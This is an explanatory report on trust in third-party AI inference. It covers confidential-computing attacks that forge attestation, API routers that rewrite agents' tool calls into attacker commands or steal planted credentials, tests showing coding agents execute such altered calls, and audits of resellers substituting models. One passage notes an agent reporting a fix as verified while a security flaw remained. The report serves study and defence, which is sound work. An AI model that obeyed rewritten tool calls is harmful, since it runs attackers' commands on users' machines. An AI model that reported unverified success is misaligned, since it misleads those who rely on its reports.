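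Both of these services support features on people's own devices, but a business can instead rent a confidential machine and run an open model on it. InfoQ reported that Google Cloud was previewing such machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, which it presented as a cheaper alternative to machines with the H100. DigiCert, a certificate company, provides separate attestation, so a customer doesn't have to rely only on Google's verification. In November Google added a confidential version of its own AI chip, with AMD processors as hosts, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. The clinic would choose the software image and know which measurement to expect, but it would have to maintain the server and could not load a model whose weights the developer keeps secret.

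A confidential machine can also sit in the customer's building and run someone else's secret model. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only after the machine proves that it is running the agreed software. The customer's data then stays in the building without the customer being able to see the weights. Google sells Gemini to large organisations to run on their own premises with this kind of protection. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes a prototype for parties that distrust each other, and warns that neither side can take back data it has already released if the attested state later changes.

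| Arrangement | Whom the user still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's servers | Apple, in nearly every role |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Apple for the software; Intel, NVIDIA and Google for the hardware; Google for the building |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google, in nearly every role |
| Rented confidential GPU machine | The chip makers, the cloud company for the building, and whoever prepares the software image |
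| A developer's secret model in the clinic's building | The chip makers, and the developer's software not to send letters out; the clinic can block its network access |

The last arrangement asks the most of the developer, who has to trust the clinic not to open the case and attack the hardware.

### How much speed the protection costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, first with the protection on and then off. The protection reduced throughput, the amount of text the server can process in a given time, by about 1 to 3% when the server was well configured and by 30 to 40% when it ran standard software without special settings.

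Most of that gap comes from how the main processor sends work to the GPU. Each submission crosses an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer than usual. In a test that imitated one step of text generation, the processor made about 181 submissions. The step took 2.41 times as long as without protection when the processor sent them one at a time, but 1.04 times as long when it recorded them all in advance and replayed them as one unit.

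Large models lose performance in a second way, because they run on several GPUs and the hardware encrypts the traffic between them. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% of its performance on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training, which involves far more of this traffic, lost 10 to 13%.

Both authors work at Confidential.ai, but academic results on older chips are broadly similar. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a slowdown of 4 to 8% on NVIDIA's H100, which shrank as inputs got longer and the server handled more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200. A clinic that processes one short letter at a time on its own confidential machine would probably see a larger slowdown than a big provider that combines thousands of customers' requests.

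Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between separate servers. The 16 processors that run Kimi K2 would fill two machines like theirs, so the 1 to 3% figure may not hold for a model of that size.

### Attacks that start with a hand inside the server

To encrypt more memory on servers, chip makers gave up some protection. Intel's earlier design for personal computers supported at most 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, according to Chuang's team, whose attack is described below. To reach a terabyte, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. It also dropped a guarantee called freshness, so the processor can no longer check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

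Researchers have exploited both gaps with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. In 2025 two teams used interposers against servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel acknowledged that both attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, could expose attestation keys on its chips. On AMD machines, according to Keysight (2025), the researchers recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a backdoored one started. The security processor then attested the backdoored machine as genuine.

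*TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, extended this kind of attack to the DDR5 memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and must run a modified operating system on it. The interposer only records memory traffic, but because the encryption is deterministic, the attacker can recognise data that has appeared before. When a program signs something, it reads entries from a table, and its secret key determines which ones. The attacker learns what each entry looks like when encrypted, sees which ones the program reads, and reconstructs the key from a single signature.

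In this way the researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates installed. With that key, an attacker can sign a report that gives any measurement for any computer, even one with no protection. The researchers also presented a GPU report from another machine as their own, and ran AI workloads outside any protected region while passing NVIDIA's attestation. In the clinic's case, every check in the six steps would succeed, and the operator would read the letter.

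The DDRop attack, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, makes memory discard new data. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) put the cost of parts at $159. The attacker needs brief physical access to the machine once, to install a board, and does the rest through software that controls the host. To block a write, the board introduces an error into the command and cuts off the memory module's error signal. The module drops the command, the processor doesn't detect the failure, and the old data stays in place.

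On Intel TDX, the DDRop attack stopped the trusted firmware from clearing a new page table, the list that determines which memory a virtual machine can reach. Entries that the attacker had planted there earlier remained and gave the attacker's own virtual machine access to any address. The attacker could then switch a victim's machine into debug mode, copy its memory in readable form and restore the original settings. The attacker could also overwrite the recorded measurement of a rogue machine so that it passed attestation as a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated the memory reading only in TDX's default mode. TDX's stricter optional mode does not stop the forged measurement.

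Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) breaks AMD's SEV-SNP with software alone. While the system starts, the attack diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls, so a key table of memory permissions never gets set up. A malicious operator can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) also uses software to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's first-generation SEV-SNP processors. *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

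The chip makers' responses depend on the type of attack. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks are out of scope, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel told Chuang's team that an update cannot change the memory encryption on existing processors. The companies do accept responsibility for some software attacks. AMD, for example, assigned SKYFALL an official vulnerability number. But Intel put the burden on customers in *TDXRay* (2026), its response to a study in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from memory access patterns. Intel said that software inside the protected machine can prevent this if it follows Intel's guidance.

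Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre and fears only remote intruders. But many customers choose confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator, who has physical access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. If a court ordered an operator to preserve requests, a stateless server would have none stored, but a government with physical access might be able to collect new ones.

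Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers verify the machine's location or accept only specific processors known to be in secure buildings. Some services have begun to do both. The clinic therefore has more reason to trust a valid report from a large cloud company with guarded buildings than one from a small reseller that won't disclose where its machines are. It also has reason to keep removing names from letters before sending them to protected hardware.

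### Computing on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption hides the letter without relying on a chip maker or a locked building. The clinic encrypts the letter with a key that never leaves its own computer, and the provider runs the model on the encrypted numbers. The provider can combine two encrypted numbers to get the encryption of their sum or product. A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so the provider can calculate an encrypted answer that only the clinic can decrypt. However, each operation adds a little noise, and the provider has to run a refresh step, which takes a lot of computation, before the noise makes the answer unreadable. The provider also has to approximate other steps, such as finding the largest of several values, with long sequences of additions and multiplications.

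This makes the method extremely slow for language models. *Cachemir* (2026), a research system, takes just under 100 seconds on a GPU to produce one token with Llama-3-8B, a small open model by current standards. A 200-token reply to the clinic would take about five and a half hours. Sorting a letter into a department is a better candidate because it needs only one pass through a model. *THOR* (2024) ran BERT, a much smaller model often used to classify text, on 128 encrypted tokens in about ten minutes on one GPU. But the clinic's own computer could run BERT on the unencrypted letter in about a second, so the encrypted version would make sense only if the provider had a classifier that it refused to share.

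## Routers that can read and rewrite the exchange

A router decrypts both the request and the reply in an ordinary exchange, so its operator can read a booking and change it. If the clinic encrypts its letter for a protected machine at the provider, a router can carry the letter but can't read it.

### Why encryption does not stop the router

To alter this traffic, an outsider would have to break the cipher, forge a certificate or hijack the network route. The router's operator can alter it without doing any of these, because the clinic entered the router's address as its endpoint. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the response-path integrity gap. The customer has agreed to let the router read the traffic, but no technical measure prevents the router from changing it.

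A reply can contain both text for people to read and instructions for software to carry out, such as a tool call. On a direct connection, the customer's software can assume that the tool call came from the provider. It assumes the same when a router is in the path, even though the router may have changed the call. Suppose the model's reply tells a clinic's software to book an urgent appointment, and the router changes "urgent" to "routine". Both are valid values, so the software books a later slot. It can't detect the change because it never receives the original reply.

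A request can also pass through several routers. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller pools keys from a larger aggregator, which sends its traffic through the commercial router OpenRouter to the model's host. Each company in the chain can read and change everything, but the developer chose only the first. If one of them alters a reply, honest companies later in the chain cannot tell.

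Adding a router usually means changing one setting. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter and found 25 where a custom endpoint would make sense. Of those, 23 let users supply their own key or endpoint.

### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested how often routers abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account at each router and connected a coding agent, a program that uses a model to edit code and run commands on a computer.

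According to Crosley, the agent worked on realistic programming tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes. The agent carried out every tool call that came back, and a second AI agent reviewed the suspicious ones. The researchers also planted bait in the traffic. It included a canary credential, which was a login for Amazon's cloud service AWS that they monitored for use by anyone else, and the private key to a small sum in the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

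| Behaviour observed | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call into an attacker's command or software package | 1 | 8 |
| Made such changes only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Took the planted Ethereum funds (under $50) | 0 | 1 |

The researchers counted a changed tool call only if it would run a command or install a package that an attacker controlled. They counted an AWS credential only if someone later used it. The table would therefore omit a router that stored credentials for later, or that changed a date or an answer.

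A short trial would have revealed nothing wrong with the two routers that changed replies only under certain conditions. Passing such a test is therefore not enough to show that a router can be trusted, and the researchers may have missed other routers like these.

The sample covers one part of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones ran one of two open-source packages. The study left out enterprise and invitation-only routers and did not test well-known services such as OpenRouter. The 28 paid routers are also too few to give a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample, one case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

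### Traffic that ends up with strangers

Liu and colleagues also studied how traffic from an honest router can reach untrusted parties. In one experiment, they leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Strangers used the key to process 100 million tokens with the model GPT-5.4. The traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at least one session contained several other credentials. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator, an unrelated person or someone further along a chain of routers had used the key.

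In the other experiment, the researchers set up decoy routers with weak security on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people then began routing their own traffic through the decoys. This traffic came to about 2 billion tokens and included 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

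In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking its user. If criminals had operated the decoys, they could have run a command on any of these users' machines by altering a single reply. The users had not chosen the decoys and could not see that their traffic went through them. A customer that checks its own router carefully may still be exposed if that router buys access from someone else.

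### What coding agents do with an altered reply

The survey counted dishonest routers but did not measure how often ordinary users' agents would carry out an altered command. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested this on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The researchers recorded each agent solving real programming problems, then replayed the model's replies with one change, so that they could attribute any difference to that change and not to the model's randomness.

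The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, with 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and attacking the software supply chain. They tried each call on three problems, which gave 1,200 runs per setting, and at four levels of subtlety. With automatic approval on, none of the four agents blocked any of the malicious calls at any level.

More restrictive settings did not help. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent should read files but not change them, but this restriction is an instruction in the prompt, so the agent still carried out the injected call. Some agents ask a model to review risky actions, but in this set-up the review request went through the same router. The study left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so it does not show how many of these calls an attentive developer would catch.

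The developer might notice little wrong with the finished work. In tests of the least subtle kind of change with Claude Code, the share of completed tasks fell by 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with models from Kimi and Qwen.

Luo and colleagues tested a router that altered bug fixes so that the code still appeared to do its job but contained a security flaw. They ran the public tests that a developer would see and a hidden security test. In 60 cases from Django, a widely used web framework, 69.0% of the altered fixes failed the hidden test, compared with 10.5% of the unaltered ones. The altered fixes passed the public tests 51.7% of the time, somewhat less often than the unaltered ones.

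The effect was clearer on APPS, a collection of programming exercises, where the researchers tested five models on 100 problems each. Altered solutions passed the public tests 62.4% of the time, compared with 65.4% for unaltered ones. Of the altered solutions that passed, 99.7% had the weakened behaviour. These figures come from single runs, and a hidden test only approximates real security. But the researchers also followed one case through the production version of Claude Code. Changing a single line reopened a flaw that lets attackers run scripts in a visitor's browser, yet all the unit tests passed and the agent reported that the fix was verified.

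The problem extends beyond code. On a benchmark of agents in ten roles, the altered replies redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, while prompt injection, which puts hostile instructions in the text a model reads, succeeded in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues warn against treating these figures as directly comparable. A model can refuse a hostile instruction, but it cannot refuse a change that someone makes to its reply after it has answered. Better safety training at the provider would therefore not protect the clinic from its router.

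### When someone takes over an honest router

A router can also become dangerous without its operator's knowledge. LiteLLM is an open-source router that companies can run on their own servers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public site Python developers install software from. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, server keys and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's but did not belong to the project.

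The attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner that looks for known security flaws, which LiteLLM's build system used without fixing which version to run. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that a compromised version of Trivy ran during a scan. It could read long-lived credentials for publishing new releases because all the build steps shared the environment that held them. Liu and colleagues instead describe the attack as dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one, but LiteLLM's own account points to stolen credentials.

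The incident affected people who installed or updated LiteLLM from PyPI that day without specifying a version, including those who got it as part of another program. It did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service or its official packaged image, which used fixed versions of its components. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports over 2,500 affected organisations, but that entry is an AI-generated summary and the figure needs confirmation.

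LiteLLM's disclosures describe stolen secrets but do not mention altered replies. However, both malicious versions changed the file that runs the router, and Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker in that position could rewrite any tool call passing through it.

LiteLLM has since separated the steps of its build system, begun replacing long-lived publishing credentials with short-lived ones, and started signing its software images so that users can check where they came from. In October it was investigating another incident. *Incident Report* (Lu, 2026) records that LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and had switched by 15 November to a method that needs no stored key.

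Ordinary bugs can also expose a router's keys. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let anyone with a valid login have its provider keys sent to an address they chose. LiteLLM released fixed versions in August 2026. If the clinic ran its own router, it would no longer have to trust a stranger to run one, but it would have to install such fixes promptly and protect every provider key stored there.

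### What the customer can do alone

If the clinic can do without the router's conveniences, its simplest defence is to connect directly to the provider. Otherwise, it can check each tool call before carrying it out. Liu and colleagues tested two such checks, along with a log, on artificial examples.

The first check was a strict gate that let commands download only from listed sites and install only listed packages. It blocked all 1,000 malicious examples and wrongly blocked 1.0% of harmless commands. But in a separate test, an attacker who knew about the gate got past it every time.

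An allowlist did much worse in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, stopping only 31 to 44% of malicious calls. This is probably because the study also included calls that wrote bugs or edited files. Those calls don't have to contact an unknown site or install anything, so the allowlist had nothing to check.

The second check scored each tool call for unusual features, such as risky command patterns. It flagged 89.0% of the plain attacks and about half of the more evasive ones, along with 6.7% of harmless calls. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the plain attacks and almost none of those that swapped one software package for another. The log, which took about 1.26 kilobytes per entry, did not prevent attacks, but investigators could use it after an incident to identify which sessions and credentials had gone through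 a particular router.

A separate model can also review each action, if the customer contacts it without going through the router. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, four reviewers blocked 50 to 64% of the crudest malicious calls and 39 to 51% of the subtlest. Between 9% and 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless, depending on the reviewer and the type of attack.

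These checks test whether an action looks dangerous, not whether the model requested it. The clinic's software can reject a booking for a department that doesn't exist, but if a router changes "urgent" to "routine", the booking will still look normal. The software could hold every booking until a receptionist has compared it with the letter, which would catch many changes but would lose most of the time saved.

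Customers also need to make sure a gate fails safely. Crosley notes that in Claude Code, a checking script that crashes or times out does not by itself block the action. In a session with automatic approval, the command then runs. A mistyped file path can switch off the check without warning.

None of these measures stops a router from copying what it reads. The clinic can send fewer identifying details and keep its other passwords out of prompts. It should also replace any credential that has passed through a router it no longer trusts.

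### Signing the part that software carries out

The provider could sign each tool call so the clinic's software can confirm it arrived unchanged. Email has used a similar method, called DKIM, for years, because messages pass through mail servers that the sender doesn't control.

Honest routers often make harmless changes to a reply, such as reordering its fields or removing spaces. If the provider signed the exact bytes, these changes would break the signature and the clinic would reject genuine replies. Luo and colleagues designed *sign-c* to ignore such differences. A program on the provider's side reduces the reply to a standard form that contains only the tool calls, in order, and the reason the model stopped. It then signs

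b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s identifies the session, t is the turn in the conversation, q is the request and c is the part of the reply that software carries out. κ is the conversion to standard form, and H is a hash. A small program on the clinic's machine repeats the calculation on the reply it received and passes on the tool call only if the result and the signature match. Changing "urgent" to "routine" changes the last hash. Reusing yesterday's signed reply also fails, because the session, turn and request are part of what the provider signed.

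A dishonest router might delete the signature and pretend that the provider doesn't sign replies. To prevent this, the clinic's program stores the provider's public key in advance, along with a record that this route requires a signature. It has to get both without going through the router, for example directly from the provider's website. The router can still refuse to deliver replies, but the clinic will notice.

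In tests, *sign-c* caught every altered reply, including 353 APPS solutions and 58 Django fixes, and rejected none of 694 genuine agent replies. Signing, checking and an optional layer of encryption added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took to answer. The false-rejection test covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not routers that reassemble streamed replies or translate between providers' formats. Such routers are common and could cause genuine replies to be rejected.

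The signature doesn't cover ordinary text. If the model books an urgent appointment and also writes a message telling the patient to keep taking a drug, a router could change the message without invalidating the signature. Signing also doesn't hide the exchange from the router. The optional encryption does, except for details such as the model's name, but it ends at the provider's signing program, so the provider can still read the letter.

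### Receipts for the whole exchange

AEX, Guan's signed-receipt design, covers the patient message as well as the booking because it hashes the complete request and reply. It first puts the data into a standard form, so differences in spacing and field order don't change the hash. A router with a good reason to make a larger change, such as adding a setting or removing private details, can attach its own signed receipt. The clinic can then see which company made the change and decide whether to trust it, but the receipt does not prove that the change was harmless.

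Streaming needs extra steps because the reply arrives in pieces. AEX calculates a running hash, in which each new value combines the previous value with the hash of the next piece:

chain(i) = H(chain(i − 1), H(piece i))

The provider signs the final value. If a router removes, changes or swaps any piece, the clinic gets a different value. The provider can also sign intermediate values, so the clinic can confirm part of a reply before the rest arrives. Without intermediate signatures, a coding agent that acts on the first tool call in a stream may run a malicious command before it can check the final signature. The clinic should wait for a valid receipt before it books anything.

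The clinic can mark the receipt as required, in which case the service should return an error if it can't provide one. For this purpose, the clinic should also insist on the provider's own signature, because a receipt signed by the router shows only what the router reported receiving from the provider.

In Guan's prototype, checking a receipt took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on how many signed changes it listed and whether the reply was streamed. The prototype ran on one machine with a simulated provider, so these times exclude the delays of a real network.

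### A router that its operator cannot look inside

AEGIS, a design by Xie and colleagues, requires no change by the provider. The part of the router that handles readable text runs in a protected region of the router's server, and the clinic checks the region's attestation before sending the letter. Accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay outside the region, where the operator controls them. The protected code contains a fixed list of provider addresses, which the operator can choose from but cannot add to.

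The researchers kept the protected part small so that outsiders could review it. It has 851 lines of code, or 1,236 by a broader count that gives 10,434 for the most similar open-source router. They planted ten security faults and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The researchers treat this as a sign that small code is practical to review, not as proof that an agent would find every fault.

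To stay small, the protected code passes requests and replies along unchanged, so it doesn't translate between providers' formats. A customer that uses a router for its single common format would lose that convenience.

AEGIS blocked all four classes of attack from the 428-router study: altered tool calls, swapped software packages, changes made only under certain conditions, and theft of secrets. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 2.0 were for the protection itself and 3.7 for ordinary relaying. The delay grew to 52 milliseconds for a 1-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte one. These delays are small compared with a model call, which takes about a second.

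The operator can still see the size and timing of messages, the provider and account used, and the number of tokens. Xie and colleagues warn that someone with enough of this information can sometimes reconstruct the text of a streamed reply from the lengths of its pieces. The router's operator can do this more easily than an ordinary eavesdropper, because it sees all the traffic and can use its own accounts to collect training examples. AEGIS doesn't pad messages to hide their length, although its designers suggest adding padding inside the protected code, where the operator could not turn it off. The design also doesn't cover physical attacks on the hardware, which the operator of a small router could carry out in its own server room.

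### Evidence of the route taken

A router may deliver the text unchanged but send the request somewhere the clinic did not agree to, or charge too much for it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) addresses this with a contract that the customer's software sends with each request. The contract lists the permitted providers, models and addresses, which of them the router may try first, which failures allow it to switch to another, the maximum number of attempts, and the agreed prices.

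For example, the clinic could require its usual provider first and permit a second only if the first times out. If the router tries the second provider first, it breaks the contract even though that provider is on the list. Software in a protected region of the router enforces the contract. It also prevents a switch once any of the reply has reached the customer, so that no reply combines text from two models.

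At the end, the protected software signs a record of every attempt, the complete reply, the provider's token count and the expected charge. It calculates the charge as

charge = [p_in × (n_in − n_cached) + p_cached × n_cached + p_out × n_out] ÷ 1,000,000

where n is the number of tokens of each kind and p is the price per million. Suppose a referral uses 3,000 input tokens, 1,000 of them from a cache, and 200 output tokens, at invented prices of $3, $0.30 and $15. The charge is $0.0093. A router that billed the clinic for 60,000 extra input tokens would have to explain why its invoice did not match the signed record.

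In controlled tests, the checks added 0.442 milliseconds at the 95th percentile when the system handled one request at a time. A prototype on Amazon's protected machines completed 30 live requests. Each used a single route, so the live test did not cover switching between providers. The record shows which address the router contacted and how many tokens the provider reported, but it cannot show that the provider counted them correctly or ran the advertised model.

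### Whose cooperation each defence needs

| Defence | Who has to take part | Can the clinic detect or prevent a changed tool call? | Can the router's operator read the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlists, screening and logs | Only the customer | Sometimes | Yes |
| *sign-c* | The provider | Yes | No, if the optional encryption is on |
| AEX | The provider, for proof that the reply came from it | Yes, including changes to ordinary text | Yes |
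| AEGIS | The router's operator | Yes | No, but it sees sizes, timing and usage |
| Wang and Tian's contracts | The router's operator | Yes | No, but it sees similar details |

AEGIS and the contracts protect the exchange only at routers that use them. If a protected router forwards a request to an unprotected one, the second operator can read and change it. The cheapest resellers have little reason to install software that limits what they can do. The designs help only customers who refuse to use a router without a valid attestation.

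If a provider signs its replies, customers can detect a changed reply however many routers the request passed through, but they cannot add the signature themselves. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls. In the October revision, Crosley still describes signing as something providers have yet to offer. Signing and checking took only a few milliseconds in the tests, so speed does not appear to be the main obstacle. Providers would have to agree on a format, publish their keys and keep signatures working as their APIs change.

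Any such format should also let providers replace the signature algorithm, because unreleased models have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* of 5 December 2026. The statement does not name the affected algorithms. AEX and *sign-c* both use the Ed25519 signature scheme by default. Every AEX receipt names its algorithm, which would make it easier to switch to one of the newer post-quantum standards that the two companies say are unaffected.

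## Testing from outside which model is answering

A provider's signature can show the clinic that nobody changed a reply on the way, but not which model produced it. Cryptographic and hardware proofs of which model ran need the provider's cooperation. Without it, the clinic can only send prompts and study the replies, usually by comparing them with replies from a reference deployment, which is a trusted copy of the model.

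### Why an endpoint may serve something else

Providers that substitute a different model usually do it to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises the Llama model with 405 billion parameters but serves the 70-billion version. A provider can also save money less visibly by quantizing the model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 halves the memory the weights take up, so the model fits on fewer processors.

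A provider can also save money without changing the model's weights. It can cut off long inputs, because the key-value cache grows with every token, or limit how much the model reasons before it answers. If it cut the clinic's longest referrals, the model might not receive the medication list on the last page. The provider can also change the answers by adding a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to keep replies short.

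Some substitutions happen for reasons other than profit. When the servers for one version of a model are full, a provider may send requests to another version. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report about LM Studio, a program for running models, whose server ignored the requested model name when only one model was running.

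### Why one different answer proves nothing

At ordinary temperature settings, the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, but identical requests can still get different replies.

The model's probabilities come from very long sums, and computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the processor, the serving software and how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

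Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services and to their own copies of two small open models, always choosing the most likely token. The services' replies never exactly matched the local ones. Very short answers vary less. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers at temperature zero, three times per question. The answers stayed the same for 90.4% of the questions when one company served the model, and for 84.5% when he pooled answers from the companies serving it.

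Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned could often name their family and developer, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" usually made a different model claim to be Llama. A tester therefore has to collect many replies and check whether their overall pattern fits the advertised model.

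### The shadow API audit

Shadow APIs are unofficial resellers' endpoints that claim to give access to a provider's model but do not disclose their upstream route. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for them in published research. They began with 2,113 papers with released code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called language models through an API, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched code on GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs, and repeated the search with each new address they found. In total, they identified 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which were published at peer-reviewed conferences or in journals.

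Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

From September to December 2025, the team tested three popular resellers, which it labelled A, E and H. It bought access to eight models from each, for 24 endpoints in total, and sent the same prompts with the same settings to the official APIs. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through all three resellers. On a legal reasoning test, its scores through the resellers were 40 to 43 points lower than through the official API. Scores for other models generally fell much less. Across the mathematics and science tests, reseller E's scores were on average only 2.64 points lower than the official ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through reseller A on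 a mathematics competition.

To identify the models, the researchers used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool. It sends a fixed set of questions, converts the replies into a list of numbers and finds the closest entry in a database of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest entry was a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model, but at a distance more than 25% greater than the official API's. Some of the mismatches came with revealing prices:

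| Advertised model | Service | Closest fingerprint | Price compared with the official one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | The same |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1.09 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About 7 times |

Customers could not protect themselves by paying more. Among the 24 endpoints, price did not predict how much accuracy fell.

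A fingerprint mismatch is weaker evidence than the table may suggest. Service H's GPT-5-mini matched the more expensive GPT-5, and a reseller has no obvious reason to give customers more than they paid for. For GPT-5 at services A and E, the fingerprint pointed to GLM-4-9B, yet scores on the mathematics competition fell by only 2.22 to 7.78 points. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 3.33% on that test, so scores would probably have fallen much further if GLM-4-9B had answered every question. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the services may have used different models for different requests.

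The team checked its methods on six endpoints of its own, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed the substitute in 5%. These rates come from three known substitutions, so they may not hold for everything a reseller might do.

An endpoint can also pass a fingerprint test and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint at all three services where its medical score collapsed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced, which would leave the fingerprint intact but make answers to hard questions worse. If they are right, a clinic that checked only the model's identity would have approved an endpoint that got most medical questions wrong.

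Safety research can go wrong in the same way. In one test of an attack that tricks models into answering harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash received a harmfulness score of 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. A researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated how vulnerable the official model was to the attack.

Zhang and colleagues treat a match to another model as evidence of substitution, but not proof, and a pass as a lack of such evidence. They can't tell whether a substitute is a quantized, retrained or older version. Their findings about model identity apply to the three services during those months, not to the other 14.

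### Comparing two sets of answers

LLMmap asks which known model an endpoint most resembles. A statistical test can ask a narrower question, namely whether the endpoint's replies could have come from the reference deployment. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the version on which most later work builds. The tester sends the same prompts to both systems and calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

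MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two independent replies from the reference, and y and y′ are two from the endpoint. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two replies are, and E means the average. The formula compares the similarity of replies from the same source with the similarity of replies from different sources. If the two systems behave identically, the result is zero.

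Suppose the clinic asks an ambiguous question with two possible answers, A for cardiology and B for neurology. The reference answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, while the endpoint answers each half the time. The simplest kernel gives 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 if they don't, so each average is the chance that two answers agree:

| Pair of answers | Chance that they agree |
|---|---|
| Two from the reference | 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 |
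| Two from the endpoint | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
| One from each | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

This gives MMD² = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08.

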